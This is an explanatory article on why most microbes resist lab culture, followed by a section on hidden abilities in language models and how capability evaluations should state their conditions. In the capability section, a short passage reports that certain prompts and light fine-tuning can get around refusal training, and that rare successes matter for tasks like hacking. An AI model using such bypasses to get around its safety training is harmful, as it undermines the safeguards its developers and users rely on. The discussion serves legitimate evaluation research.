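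Rich media also favour fast growers, which can take over a plate before slower microbes become visible. Crowding adds to this problem. In 2004 tests of soil bacteria, Davis, Joseph and Janssen obtained higher counts for the same soil when they put fewer cells on each plate. Diluting the nutrients may not remove all the extra food, since *Gelling and reducing agents are potential carbon and energy sources* presents evidence that some microbes can feed on the gel itself.

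A longer wait helps only if the medium is suitable. *Characterization of Congregicoccus parvus gen. nov., sp. nov., a novel slow-growing ultramicrobacterium* describes a bacterium that formed no visible colonies on four rich media in two weeks. On weaker media, colonies became visible on day 8 and were fully formed by day 14.

Dilution-to-extinction avoids both the gel and most of the competition. The laboratory dilutes a sample in liquid medium until small wells receive an average of one cell each, then waits for the cells to multiply. At that dilution, about 37% of wells receive exactly one cell and 26% receive two or more.

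The soil experiment that reported about 20% culturability after 11 weeks used this method, with an average of five cells per well. Many wells still produced a pure culture because most of the cells did not grow. The soil came from 55 centimetres below a conifer forest in Arizona and contained very little organic matter. The researchers prepared two liquid media with the same minerals and vitamins but a 100-fold difference in organic carbon and amino acids, and filled 288 wells with each. They checked for growth with a flow cytometer, which can detect populations far too sparse to cloud the liquid.

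*Influence of Substrate Concentration on the Culturability of Heterotrophic Soil Microbes* reports a higher yield on the weak medium, but the difference was statistically significant only at week 4. By week 11, 119 wells showed growth on the weak medium and 95 on the richer one. The richer medium may have delayed some cells' growth without preventing it.

Those counts seem to imply a yield below 20%. The formula that microbiologists use for clear tubes converts growth in 119 of 288 wells to an average of 0.53 growing cells per well, or about 11% of the five put in. The same calculation gives about 8% for the richer medium. Both yields are still many times higher than the 0.5% in the median experiment that Lloyd and colleagues collected.

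The two media differed much more in which bacteria they grew than in how many. All 46 cultures of the genus *Nocardioides* came from the weak medium, while 38 of the 45 *Mycobacterium* cultures came from the richer one. The nutrient level made no significant difference for another large group, the Alphaproteobacteria. So two media can give similar totals while missing different microbes.

### Which microbes a marine plate favours

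The microbes that fail to grow on ZoBell marine agar can be far from a random selection, so its colonies may not be a fair sample of the community. Heins and Harder suspected that the medium favours bacteria that live on or around particles, such as algae and the sticky material they release. Under the microscope, fewer than 1% of the bacteria in their North Sea samples were attached to particles.

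The researchers left a litre of seawater in a cone-shaped vessel for three hours to separate the groups. Particles sank to the bottom, carrying bacteria with them, and other bacteria swam down after them. The researchers also caught particles on filters. On average, 0.67% of cells from whole seawater and from fractions with few particles formed colonies, compared with 5.7% of cells washed off the filters and 25% of cells that had settled in the cone. The 25% average is very uncertain because it comes from six measurements that ranged from 0.9% to 100%.

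Most colonies nevertheless came from the free-living fractions, which contained far more cells. Bacteria that feed on particles also spend part of their lives swimming between them, so Heins and Harder used gene sequences to identify the colony formers' usual habitat. They matched the colonies to 249 sequence variants in the original samples. Of these, 124 were more common among particle-associated bacteria, 21 were more common among free-living ones and 19 were about equally common in both. The other 85 appeared only in the separated fractions, not in whole seawater. Heins and Harder count these as particle-associated, which brings that group to 84% of the variants. If the 85 are excluded, the share is 76%.

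Bacteria that live on particles are probably better prepared for a rich plate because they are exposed to bursts of food, for instance when algae break open. By contrast, SAR11, the group that includes *Pelagibacter*, makes up more than 30% of the bacteria in coastal waters but does not form visible colonies on plates.

Repeating the same plate count would not reveal this bias. Heins and Harder sequenced the growth from 407 plates and found 1,336 variants that had clearly grown, only 42 of which were less than 95% similar to a described microbe. They concluded that decades of work with this medium had already found nearly all the common genera it can grow. A laboratory that used only this medium might therefore think it knew the sea's bacteria well.

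### Why staying alive is not enough

A cell that can grow in liquid may still fail to form a colony on a solid surface. In 1979 Kogure and colleagues gave marine bacteria a little food and a drug that blocks cell division. Cells that could grow stretched into long threads, which the researchers counted under a microscope. The threads outnumbered the colonies on plates by several orders of magnitude.

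Liquid cultures have also recovered 35% and 50% of marine bacteria in experiments that Heins and Harder cite, compared with less than 1% on plates. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the surface, because the liquid media often contain fewer nutrients as well. Nosho, Yasuhara and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Isolation of colonization-defective Escherichia coli mutants reveals critical requirement for fatty acids* by comparing *E. coli* grown in a broth and on the same broth set with agar.

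Of the 2,599 mutant strains tested, four grew in warm broth but formed few or no colonies on warm agar. Two of the four had faults in *fabB*, a gene needed to make the unsaturated fatty acids in the cell membrane. At 39°C, the colony counts of these two strains were about 1,000 and 100 times lower than their counts in liquid. At 30°C, where the faulty gene still worked, the colony and liquid counts agreed.

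The mutants carried many other mutations, so the researchers deleted *fabB* from an otherwise normal strain. This strain grew sparsely in broth and formed no colonies on solid medium, but it grew normally in both when they added enough oleic acid, the main fatty acid in olive oil. To check whether the cells were forming colonies too small to see, they washed the cells off the solid medium and counted them. The cells had barely multiplied there, while the liquid culture had reached more than 100,000 cells per millilitre.

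Drugs that disrupt fatty acid production caused a similar gap in normal *E. coli* and in two distantly related bacteria, but ampicillin, an antibiotic that works differently, did not. The gap is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of mild poisoning. Nosho and colleagues could not explain why growth on a surface requires more fatty acids.

Starvation can create the same need in cells with no mutation. After 15 days in cold water without food, normal *E. coli* formed at least ten times as many colonies on plates with oleic acid as on plates without it. In forest soil, a mixture of two fatty acids raised the colony count about eightfold, while glycerol, added to test whether any extra food would work, had no effect. The soil result may not apply widely, because the detergent used to dissolve the fatty acids inhibits some bacteria, and more than 99% of the colonies belonged to one phylum.

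## What do microbes need that the standard plate leaves out?

Adding fatty acids to the plate helped starved *E. coli* and many soil bacteria form colonies. A single added ingredient has not been enough for other microbes. Some have grown only behind a membrane in the soil or mud they came from, and others only beside another living species.

### Seawater and the needs of SAR11

In 2002 Michael Rappé and colleagues grew SAR11 in the laboratory for the first time. This group of very small bacteria makes up as much as a quarter of the plankton in the open ocean, according to *Nano-Sized and Filterable Bacteria and Archaea*. Rappé's team used dilution-to-extinction in a medium based on sterilised seawater. The seawater already contained whatever SAR11 needs from the sea, so the team didn't have to identify it. But seawater is awkward to use in experiments because its contents vary and chemists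 have identified only some of them.

Later work identified several needs of one strain, HTCC1062. Seawater contains plenty of sulfate, which many bacteria convert into the reduced sulfur they use to build proteins, but this strain's genome lacks some of the genes for the conversion. *Elemental Composition, Phosphorous Uptake, and Characteristics of Growth of a SAR11 Strain* recounts how Tripp and colleagues followed up on this and showed that the strain needs a source of reduced sulfur. That source can be methionine, an amino acid, or DMSP, a compound that marine algae produce.

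The genome was less useful for predicting which amino acids SAR11 needs. The cell carries the genes for making all 20, yet its medium includes glycine as well as methionine. Glycolate, which the cell can turn into glycine, can replace the glycine. *Phosphoproteomics reveals essential regulatory roles of phosphorylation in marine oligotrophic bacteria* gives a recipe of artificial seawater with 100 micromoles of pyruvate per litre, 25 each of glycine and methionine, and tiny amounts of five vitamins and related compounds. These ingredients are ordinary, but it was hard to know which ones to combine and in what amounts.

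The recipe does not suit every member of the group. *Ecophysiology and genomics of the brackish water adapted SAR11 subclade IIIa* describes tests of the strain LSUCC0261. This strain could live on acetate, which HTCC1062 cannot use in place of pyruvate, but it did not grow on DMSP. Most of the results matched predictions from its genome. The exception was oxaloacetic acid, which the strain was predicted to use as a carbon source but could not.

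### Chambers that return cells to their habitat

In 2002 Kaeberlein and colleagues found a way to grow microbes without identifying what the microbes needed. They embedded cells in agar between two membranes, whose pores let dissolved substances through but kept the cells in. They then placed this diffusion chamber in an aquarium that imitated the microbes' natural environment, so that anything the cells lacked could seep in.

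Bollmann and colleagues later left chambers on freshwater sediment for four weeks and grew bacteria from groups that laboratories had rarely cultivated. *Improved cultivation and metagenomics as new tools for bioprospecting in cold environments* reports that repeated rounds in the chambers also made it possible to grow new bacteria in the laboratory.

Nichols and colleagues miniaturised the chamber in 2010. Their isolation chip, or ichip, is a plastic plate with 384 holes, each a millimetre wide. The researchers dip the plate in melted agar containing so few cells that each hole picks up about one. Once the agar sets, they cover both faces with membranes, clamp the chip shut and return it to the soil or sea. Since each cell has its own hole, fast-growing microbes cannot crowd out slow ones.

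In tests on seawater and soil, more cells and a wider variety of microbes grew in the ichip than in Petri dishes. A later review, *Screening of Marine Bioactive Antimicrobial Compounds for Plant Pathogens*, reports ichip yields of about 40% for seawater and 50% for soil. The review describes these as percentages of species, but they are more plausibly percentages of the cells loaded into the device.

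The best-known product of the ichip is teixobactin, an antibiotic that Ling and colleagues reported in 2015. They discovered it while screening bacteria from grassland soil and detected no resistance to it, according to *Emerging microfluidic technologies for microbiome research*.

*iChip increases the success of cultivation of TBT-resistant and TBT-degrading bacteria*, a study of estuary sediment, reports that some of the bacteria that grew in the ichip did not grow afterwards on synthetic medium. Because the gel inside the ichip's holes can also inhibit some microbes and slow the flow of nutrients, *Hanstruepera marina sp. nov. and Hanstruepera flava sp. nov* combined the ichip with dilution in liquid, and isolated two new species from marine sediment.

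When microbes grow in a chamber, that result alone doesn't show why. Compared with a plate, the chamber provides weaker food, minerals from the habitat and chemicals released by nearby microbes, all at once. It may also give the cells longer to start growing.

### Growth among neighbours

In *High-density microdroplet cultivation reveals the essential role of microbial interactions*, Seo, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of neighbours without putting the cells back in the soil. Microbes in soil live close together, but microbiologists spread them thinly on a plate so that each colony stays separate and pure. This also weakens any exchange of chemicals between cells. Seo and colleagues wanted to keep the cells close together without letting them mix.

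They took microbes from forest soil and from activated sludge, mixed them with a weak medium and warm liquid agarose, and broke the mixture into droplets in oil. The droplets set into gel beads 10 to 30 micrometres across. About 8% to 12% of the beads held a single cell, and most of the others were empty.

In one vessel, a detergent-like substance in the oil kept the beads apart, so each cell was on its own. For the other vessel, the researchers washed this substance off, and the watery beads stuck together in clumps of 1 to 10 millimetres, which broke up and rejoined as the oil moved. The clumps held 10 million to 100 million cells per millilitre, a density similar to that in soil, with about a tenth of a millimetre between cells.

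Two checks with *E. coli* showed that the clumps worked as intended, keeping cells in their own beads while letting dissolved substances pass between beads. The researchers mixed beads containing *E. coli* with empty ones and, after 375 hours, found no growth in the 1,000 initially empty beads they examined. When they mixed in beads containing sodium azide, a poison, the *E. coli* stopped growing.

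In the main experiment, they counted a cluster of four or more cells in a bead as a microcolony. They also spread the same samples on ordinary plates, at 5,000 cells per plate, and counted visible colonies. The table gives the average of the highest yields.

| Growing conditions | Soil | Activated sludge |
|---|---|---|
| Clumped beads | 12.3% ± 4.6 | 24.6% ± 11.5 |
| Separated beads | 1.4% ± 0.4 | 2.8% ± 0.9 |
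| Agar plate | 1.4% ± 0.8 | 1.8% ± 0.9 |

The comparison between the two kinds of bead is the most informative because the medium, the gel and the definition of growth were the same. Clumping raised the yield almost ninefold in both samples. On plates, however, Davis and colleagues had obtained higher counts from soil by putting fewer cells on each plate. These results are compatible if neighbours release useful chemicals but also take over the space, since cells in separate beads can receive the chemicals without being crowded out.

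However, part of the ninefold gain could come from differences in food and waste rather than chemical signals. A cell in a clump of beads can draw food from the empty beads around it, and its waste can diffuse away, while a cell in a separated bead has only the food in that bead.

Seo and colleagues also tested more directly whether neighbours help. They starved eight strains that they had isolated with the clumped beads, four from soil and four from sludge, and looked for other isolates whose used culture liquid raised a starved strain's colony count. They found such a helper for seven of the eight. They then grew the starved strains with their helpers in clumped beads, marking the helpers' beads with fluorescent particles to tell them apart.

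With their helpers, three of the soil strains formed microcolonies from 17%, 29% and 100% of their cells. The four sludge strains did 3.6 to 9.7 times as well with helpers as on plates or in separated beads. Beads containing the whole sludge community helped about as much.

All four sludge strains grew significantly better with the sludge community than alone in clumped beads. Shared food does not easily explain this difference. The community made no significant difference to the soil strains. These strains may benefit from other cells of their own kind, as the researchers suggest, or the extra food and space may have been enough.

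Seo and colleagues do not know which substances are responsible, or whether they wake the cells or speed up their growth. The helpers' liquid still worked after autoclaving, so at least some of the active substances withstand heat. The eight strains could already grow in the laboratory, so the experiment is better evidence that neighbours revive weakened cells than that they can make a never-cultured species grow.

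After three to four weeks, the clumped soil beads supported microbes from classes with few cultured members, such as Verrucomicrobia and Planctomycetia, while the separated soil beads still held much the same groups as at the start. With sludge, the communities in the clumped and separated beads hardly differed.

These microbes were harder to grow in ordinary culture. The researchers moved the contents of the soil beads to agar and identified 86 isolates in 21 species-level groups from the clumped beads. The separated beads gave 77 isolates in 14 groups, and the original plates gave 90 isolates in 13 groups. The number of groups unique to each kind of bead did not differ significantly. The move to agar would have eliminated any microbe that still needed its neighbours.

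### Twelve years to grow an archaeon

One deep-sea archaeon has never grown without a partner microbe. It belongs to the Asgard archaea, the closest known relatives of the cells that make up plants and animals. Biologists knew the group only from DNA until Imachi, Nobu and colleagues (2020) reported in *Isolation of an archaeon at the prokaryote–eukaryote interface* that they had grown this archaeon after 12 years of work.

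The team began with sediment from 2,533 metres below the sea surface off Japan. Before putting any in culture tubes, they kept it for more than 2,000 days in a bioreactor, a vessel with a continuous flow of medium and methane to imitate conditions at the sea floor. Several groups of uncultured microbes, including Asgard archaea, became more common in the bioreactor.

The researchers then moved samples into glass tubes with various simple foods. After about a year, one tube, which contained amino acids, short protein fragments and four antibiotics to hold back bacteria, turned faintly cloudy. Gene sequences showed that most of the cells were *Halodesulfovibrio*, a bacterium, but a few were Asgard archaea.

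The team tracked the archaeon by measuring its DNA and moved it to fresh medium whenever it reached its highest density. After six transfers, it still made up only 13% of the cells. It didn't start growing for 30 to 60 days, and then took 14 to 25 days to double. A single cell needs about 20 doublings to form a colony of a million, which would take 280 to 500 days at that rate.

The archaeon needs partners to consume its waste. When it breaks down amino acids, it releases hydrogen and a related compound, formate, and it cannot continue if these build up. Imachi and colleagues confirmed this by adding large amounts of hydrogen or formate, which stopped growth completely. Drugs that inhibit the partners also severely slowed the archaeon's growth.

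Eventually the team removed the *Halodesulfovibrio*, leaving only the archaeon and one hydrogen-consuming partner. A different species could replace that partner, so what the partner does matters more to the archaeon than which species it is. The team tried 14 other sets of conditions without increasing the yield. *Promethearchaeum syntrophicum gen. nov., sp. nov* later reported better results with yeast extract as food, but the archaeon still took about three months to reach full growth and still required a partner.

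### Waking at random

Some cells may need only time, because a dormant cell can stay inactive even on a medium that would suit it once it woke. *Microbial dormancy as an ecological and biogeochemical regulator on Earth* distinguishes responsive switching, in which a cell senses better conditions and becomes active, from spontaneous switching, in which it wakes or falls dormant at random.

According to the scout hypothesis, which Buerger and colleagues examined in 2012, single cells in a dormant population occasionally wake at random, whatever their surroundings. A scout multiplies if it finds food and may die if it doesn't, but its death is a small loss to the population, which stays dormant. *Rapid and efficient labeling by a selective organic fluorophore probe* notes that this random and infrequent waking has appeared in microbes from natural environments, in *E. coli*, and in *Mycobacterium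 smegmatis*, a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium.

If each dormant cell has the same chance $p$ of waking on any day, the share that has woken after $t$ days is

$$1 - (1 - p)^t$$

If each dormant cell had a 1% chance of waking per day, 2% of the cells would be awake after two days, 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90. The yield could rise thirtyfold between day 2 and day 90 without any change in the medium. A colony that appears late might therefore come from an ordinary, fast-growing species whose cell happened to wake late.

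Random waking could explain some of the success of diffusion chambers, which often stay in place for weeks. The *Hanstruepera* researchers suggest that dormant cells wake in the chamber and can then grow on artificial media. To separate this effect from the habitat's, a laboratory has to incubate its comparison plates for just as long.

But time cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the late-appearing soil bacteria that Kato's team retested formed visible colonies only on agar heated separately from phosphate, so the medium mattered for them. Seo and colleagues also gave clumped and separated beads the same amount of time for growth. If waking time alone determined growth, both should have given similar yields.

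### Trying many media at once

Culturomics means growing a sample under dozens or hundreds of conditions and identifying everything that grows. A research group in Marseille began using it on gut bacteria in 2012, growing samples from three volunteers under 212 sets of conditions. According to *Advances in the isolation, cultivation, and identification of gut microbes*, this produced more than 30,000 isolates.

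The method depends on identifying colonies quickly. A laser knocks molecules, mainly proteins, off a colony, and an instrument measures their masses. Software compares the pattern of masses with a library of known species. If it finds no match, the researchers sequence the colony's 16S gene.

*Extensive culturomics of 8 healthy samples enhances metagenomics efficiency* reports on cultures of stool from eight healthy people, grown under 58 sets of conditions. Of these, 22 used alcohol to select bacteria that form spores, which are tough resting cells. The researchers followed the cultures for 30 days and identified 238,092 colonies, which belonged to 494 species of bacteria, 19 of them new, and one archaeon.

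They also sequenced 16S genes from the same samples and detected 360 bacterial species. Only 165 species were found by both methods. Sequencing missed about two-thirds of the bacterial species that grew in culture, probably because many were rare. More than half of the species detected by sequencing did not appear in the cultures.

The cultured species account for 67% of the sequence readings that the software could assign to a known species. It could assign 65% of the 826,080 readings, so the cultured species account for about 44% of the total. The 44% figure is the better guide to how much of the community grew, because readings from uncultured microbes are especially likely to go unassigned.

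PLOS ONE's *Expression of Concern* (2022) states that the journal is investigating the reported ethics approval for a series of papers, including this study. The notice contains no criticism of the measurements. Another paper by the group has since been retracted over the ethics of its sampling, according to *HiBC*, which describes a public collection of gut bacteria. The same concerns have made many of the group's strains unavailable, so other laboratories cannot easily check them.

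Lau, Whelan and colleagues (2016), a Canadian team, independently reached a similar conclusion in *Capturing the diversity of the human gut microbiota through culture-enriched molecular profiling*. They used 33 media on five stool samples and cultured most of the bacteria they had identified by sequencing.

Many of the conditions in a broad search turn out to be redundant. In *Optimization and standardization of the culturomics technique for human microbiome exploration*, Diakite, Dubourg and colleagues (2020) reviewed the results from the eight stool samples and found that 25 of the 58 sets of conditions would have recovered every species. But they chose those 25 after seeing what had grown, so the same set might miss species in another person's sample.

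In other habitats, a single medium can grow a large share of the living cells. Rodrigues and de Carvalho (2022), in *Cultivating marine bacteria under laboratory conditions*, spread water from a Portuguese rock pond on 22 media, counting each dilution as a separate medium, and watched the plates for six weeks. Marine agar grew 44.6% of the living cells, and a plate with only sea salts added grew 19.4%. Every other medium grew less than 2%. Four standard rich media produced no colonies at full strength, but all four produced some when diluted.

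The 44.6% yield is far above the 0.5% that Heins and Harder obtained from North Sea water on the same general type of medium. Rock-pond bacteria may be better suited to a rich plate. The direct count was also only 45,000 cells per millilitre, which is very low for seawater. If it missed small cells, the true yield was lower. The plates still recovered only four of the ten phyla that Rodrigues and de Carvalho detected by sequencing.

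### Designing a medium from a genome

A broad search doesn't require a theory about what a microbe lacks, and it can turn up organisms nobody was looking for. But it can test only the ingredients that someone has put in the media, and just ten possible additions, each present or absent, already make 1,024 combinations. Researchers who want a particular microbe can try to narrow the choice by reading its genes first.

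*Opportunities and challenges of using metagenomic data* (Liu, Moon and colleagues, 2022) reviews several successes. In one, Tyson and colleagues studied the microbes in acidic water draining from a mine, where two groups of *Leptospirillum* lived together. Only the uncultured group had genes for taking nitrogen from the air, so the researchers isolated it by leaving nitrogen compounds out of the medium, which kept the other group from growing.

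The genome of *Tropheryma whipplei*, a bacterium that causes a rare intestinal disease, lacks the pathways for making nine amino acids. Renesto and colleagues added all nine to the medium, along with other nutrients, and grew three strains that laboratories had kept alive only inside human cells. They also isolated a new strain from a patient sample.

Pope and colleagues combined both approaches to isolate a bacterium from the foregut of a wallaby. Its partial genome included genes for using starch and urea, and an apparent gene for resistance to the antibiotic bacitracin. Their medium supplied starch as the only carbohydrate and urea as the only source of nitrogen, with bacitracin to suppress competitors.

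Genes can also help researchers pick out the right cell. Cross and colleagues used them to predict proteins on the surface of Saccharibacteria, a little-cultured phylum that lives in the human mouth. They made antibodies that stuck to these proteins, attached a fluorescent dye and sorted the live, glowing cells from saliva. They cultured three species-level lineages this way, but the method still requires a medium in which the sorted cells can grow.

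Other attempts have failed. Lavy and colleagues used genomic data to design a medium for Poribacteria, a phylum that lives mainly in sponges, but none grew. The predicted nutrients may still have been right, because the concentrations may have been wrong or the bacteria may have needed a chemical signal that the genome did not reveal. A genome can suggest what a cell eats, but it is a poor guide to how much food the cell tolerates or what it needs from its neighbours. Biologists also do not know the function of almost half the genes in KEGG, one of the main reference databases.

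### Lineages that still have not grown

Neither approach has brought most known lineages into culture. *Unbinned contigs expand known diversity in the global microbiome* estimates that the DNA in about 92,000 environmental samples comes from roughly 705,000 species of bacteria. About 20,000 of these, or less than 3%, have a cultured member.

New cultures still come mostly from familiar groups. *The microbiome of marine mat-forming cyanobacteria* reports that microbiologists formally named 1,286 new species in 2024, more than 90% of them from four phyla. None was a bacterium from a new phylum. The imbalance partly reflects where microbiologists look, but it also fits the proposal by Lloyd and colleagues that the most distant lineages have more basic reasons for not growing. The Asgard archaeon had two such reasons, since it depends on another species and grows extremely slowly.

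## What does it mean for a model to have an ability it does not show?

A microbe can be cultured only under certain conditions, and a claim about what a model can do should likewise state the conditions. "The model can multiply large numbers" may mean that it does so by default, under some prompt, with more computing or tools, or after further training. A model can succeed under one of these conditions and fail under another.

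### Four meanings of "can"

Suppose an evaluator asks a language model for 4,738 × 296, and the model immediately replies 1,398,448. The correct answer is 1,402,448. If the model usually gets problems like this wrong, it cannot do them by default.

The evaluator then adds "write out your working" to the prompt. The model writes 4,738 × 200 = 947,600, 4,738 × 90 = 426,420 and 4,738 × 6 = 28,428, and adds them to get 1,402,448. The model can therefore do the problem under some prompt, although the model itself has not changed. The new prompt also made the model write more, which uses more computation, so these two meanings of "can" overlap.

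With 30-digit numbers, the written working might exceed the token budget. A larger budget could fix that, and so could letting the model run a one-line program from a command line. In the second case, though, the program does the multiplying, and the model only has to recognise the problem and pass on the right numbers. The claim "it can multiply" may then be true only of the model with its tools.

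Finally, the evaluator might fine-tune the model on thousands of multiplications until it answers correctly right away. Saying that the original model "can" multiply then means something close to "could learn to multiply", which is a much weaker claim.

Models can behave very differently by default than when prompted. For *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three commercial models for 150 stories and 150 pieces of practical advice, then looked for problems solved by a miracle, a coincidence or some other unexplained event. None of the 300 replies contained one. When Shigemura asked the same models for examples of such solutions, they gave them in 75 of 90 trials. Shigemura was the only person labelling the replies and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions, so the true default rate may be above zero. Giving examples of such solutions is also a different task from using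 one in a story.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists face a similar problem with infants and animals, which cannot always show what they know. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip in performance but still knows the past tense of "swim".

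Infants may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists therefore tested them without requiring hand control, by showing them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not its grammar. Firestone gives a parallel case from image recognition, in which Kim and colleagues trained nine neural networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone found nothing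 in the test that put the networks at an unfair disadvantage.

Sometimes researchers can measure the difference directly. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) describes a task that two Llama models failed, one with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and one with 8 billion. The researchers measured how well each model's scores separated two kinds of case, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The smaller model reached 0.557, only slightly better than guessing, while the larger one reached 0.973. The larger model's scores ranked the cases almost perfectly but were poorly calibrated, so their actual values were misleading.

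The distinction is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as an obstacle. A person who fails to multiply 4,738 by 296 in their head may only need paper, and most people would call that a limit on performance. For a model, keeping track of intermediate results without writing them down could be an obstacle to multiplying or part of it, depending on which ability the evaluator wants to measure.

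### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a more exact definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They start from what they take to be the usual view among researchers, that a model can do X if it reliably succeeds at X under some set of conditions. They object that a model may succeed for reasons unrelated to X. For instance, the early language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues showed that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as checking whether the sentences shared words.

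Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement. On their account, a model can do X if, under some conditions, its attempts at X reliably succeed. An output counts as an attempt at X if aiming at X explains it better than any other aim. They call this "trying" for convenience, without claiming that models have intentions.

The evaluator checks for an attempt by changing the question in ways that should affect the answer and in ways that should not. For example, the model's answer should change if 4,738 becomes 4,739, but not if "×" becomes "times". The evaluator repeats this over many questions and several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates how often the rest were right.

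In the multiplication example, the model's quick answer was wrong, but it may still have been an attempt. If its answers to similar questions vary with the numbers, the model is trying and failing. When it writes out its working, its attempts succeed. On this account, succeeding under one set of conditions is enough to have the ability, so the model can multiply.

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish refusal from inability. They argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests, as developers often do, mostly changes how often it attempts the harmful task and has little effect on whether its attempts succeed. As evidence, they point out that certain prompts get around the training and that a little fine-tuning can undo it.

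This reasoning has a problem if the training works perfectly. A model that never attempted a harmful task under any prompt would seem to have lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried. To fix this, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that the model be able to take some action that would typically lead to success. The check for attempts also has limits. In translation, almost any change to the text should change the answer, so there are few harmless changes to test. If two abilities always produce the same outputs, the evaluator would have to look inside the model to distinguish them.

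### One success in a thousand

Suppose the model solves 4,738 × 296 once in a thousand attempts. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It would eventually produce the correct answer, but nobody would say it can multiply.

One success in a thousand attempts is much better than random guessing, since there are nine million seven-digit numbers. But it does not require much skill at multiplication. A model that always got four of the seven digits right and guessed the other three would succeed once in a thousand attempts on average. If the thousand attempts had covered a thousand different problems, the one success could be a memorised answer.

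If a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts, the distinction between competence and performance doesn't settle whether it has the ability, because that distinction sets no minimum success rate. The conditional account requires reliability, so on that account the model lacks the ability under these conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one for practically impossible tasks and one for tasks a model solves reliably. A success rate of one in a thousand could fall between them.

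The same rate could be enough under other conditions. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone must still pick out the right answer, which is easy for multiplication but may be the hardest part of other tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small models with the most advanced ones on command-line tasks. Repeated attempts narrowed the gap in how many tasks the models could solve, but the small models remained much worse at judging whether an attempt had succeeded. A rare success is therefore more useful where the task provides a check, as hacking does. Harding and Sharadin also accept that the threshold should depend on the ability, because even one success at something harmful may matter.

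### A prompt that contains most of the answer

Suppose we ask a model to compute 4,738 × 296 and add, "Hint: the total is 947,600 + 426,420 + 28,428." A correct reply shows that the model can add, but we still don't know whether it can multiply.

The competence distinction rightly warns that the model may perform well here without the competence, but it provides no test for this. The conditional account provides one, in which the evaluator changes 4,738 to 4,739 and leaves the hint alone. If the reply is still 1,402,448, the model was adding up the numbers in the hint. Harding and Sharadin use a simpler example, in which the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it would also be 57 if the question were 24 + 34.

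*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) treats such hints as assistance, meaning a change in the input that reduces the work a system has to do. An instruction to write out the working also helps, but it can be the same for every multiplication, so it cannot contain the answer to any particular one. Testers can guard against prompts that give away answers by fixing the prompt before they choose the problems.

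Worked examples in the prompt are harder to classify. They might only show the model which task to attempt, which is one of the effects Harding and Sharadin attribute to them. They might also explain a method the model did not know.

### Do difficult tests hide more in weaker models?

A test can hide a child's ability by making extra demands, such as remembering instructions. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether this also happens in language models and whether it affects weaker models more. They informally define a task demand as a challenge unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, putting a sum into a story adds a task demand, but using larger numbers does not, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

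They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each of four abilities, they compared a less demanding test with a more demanding one. The less demanding tests used the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Researchers can use these to calculate the probability of a given answer or sentence without asking the model anything.

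| Ability | Less demanding test | More demanding test | Did the gap shrink significantly in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer | Yes |
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Write the answer | No |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read off the word's probability | Ask what word comes next, then read off its probability | Yes |
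| Recognising grammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more grammatical | Yes |

Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training and found that the gap shrank there too, on both abilities they checked. In the Pythia models, however, the gap barely changed with size. The Pythia and OLMo models also stayed close to chance on grammar at every size when asked directly.

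These models were small by present standards, but later work supports part of the result. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested grammar with pairs of sentences built from common and rare words. They compared the probabilities the models gave the sentences, then asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable. The table shows the results for three Gemma 4 models, where guessing would give 50%.

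| Gemma 4 model | Correct by sentence probability | Correct by yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Small (E4B) | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| 31 billion parameters | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| 31 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions | 58.9% | 88.3% |

As Hu and Frank would predict, the direct question understated the small model's knowledge of grammar. But for the large model trained to follow instructions, the probabilities understated it much more than the question did. White and Arase suggest that after such training, the probability a model gives to a sentence on its own may partly reflect the style of a chat assistant.

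In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) found a similar reversal in some larger models after testing 17 models on where the emphasis in a sentence belongs. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Small models did better when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences, but the best result, 95.3%, came from asking a large Gemma model to choose between them. Pasternak attributes this to models rarely writing emphasis unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and comparing their probabilities less informative. When Pasternak replaced capitals and boldface with invented symbols, the probability method lost more accuracy than asking models to choose did.

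On a different language task, *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all but a few smaller models do better when asked directly than when judged by the probabilities they assign. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) concludes that standard prompts hide larger models' ability on 7.7% of benchmark problems, where the larger models overtake smaller ones when told to be brief.

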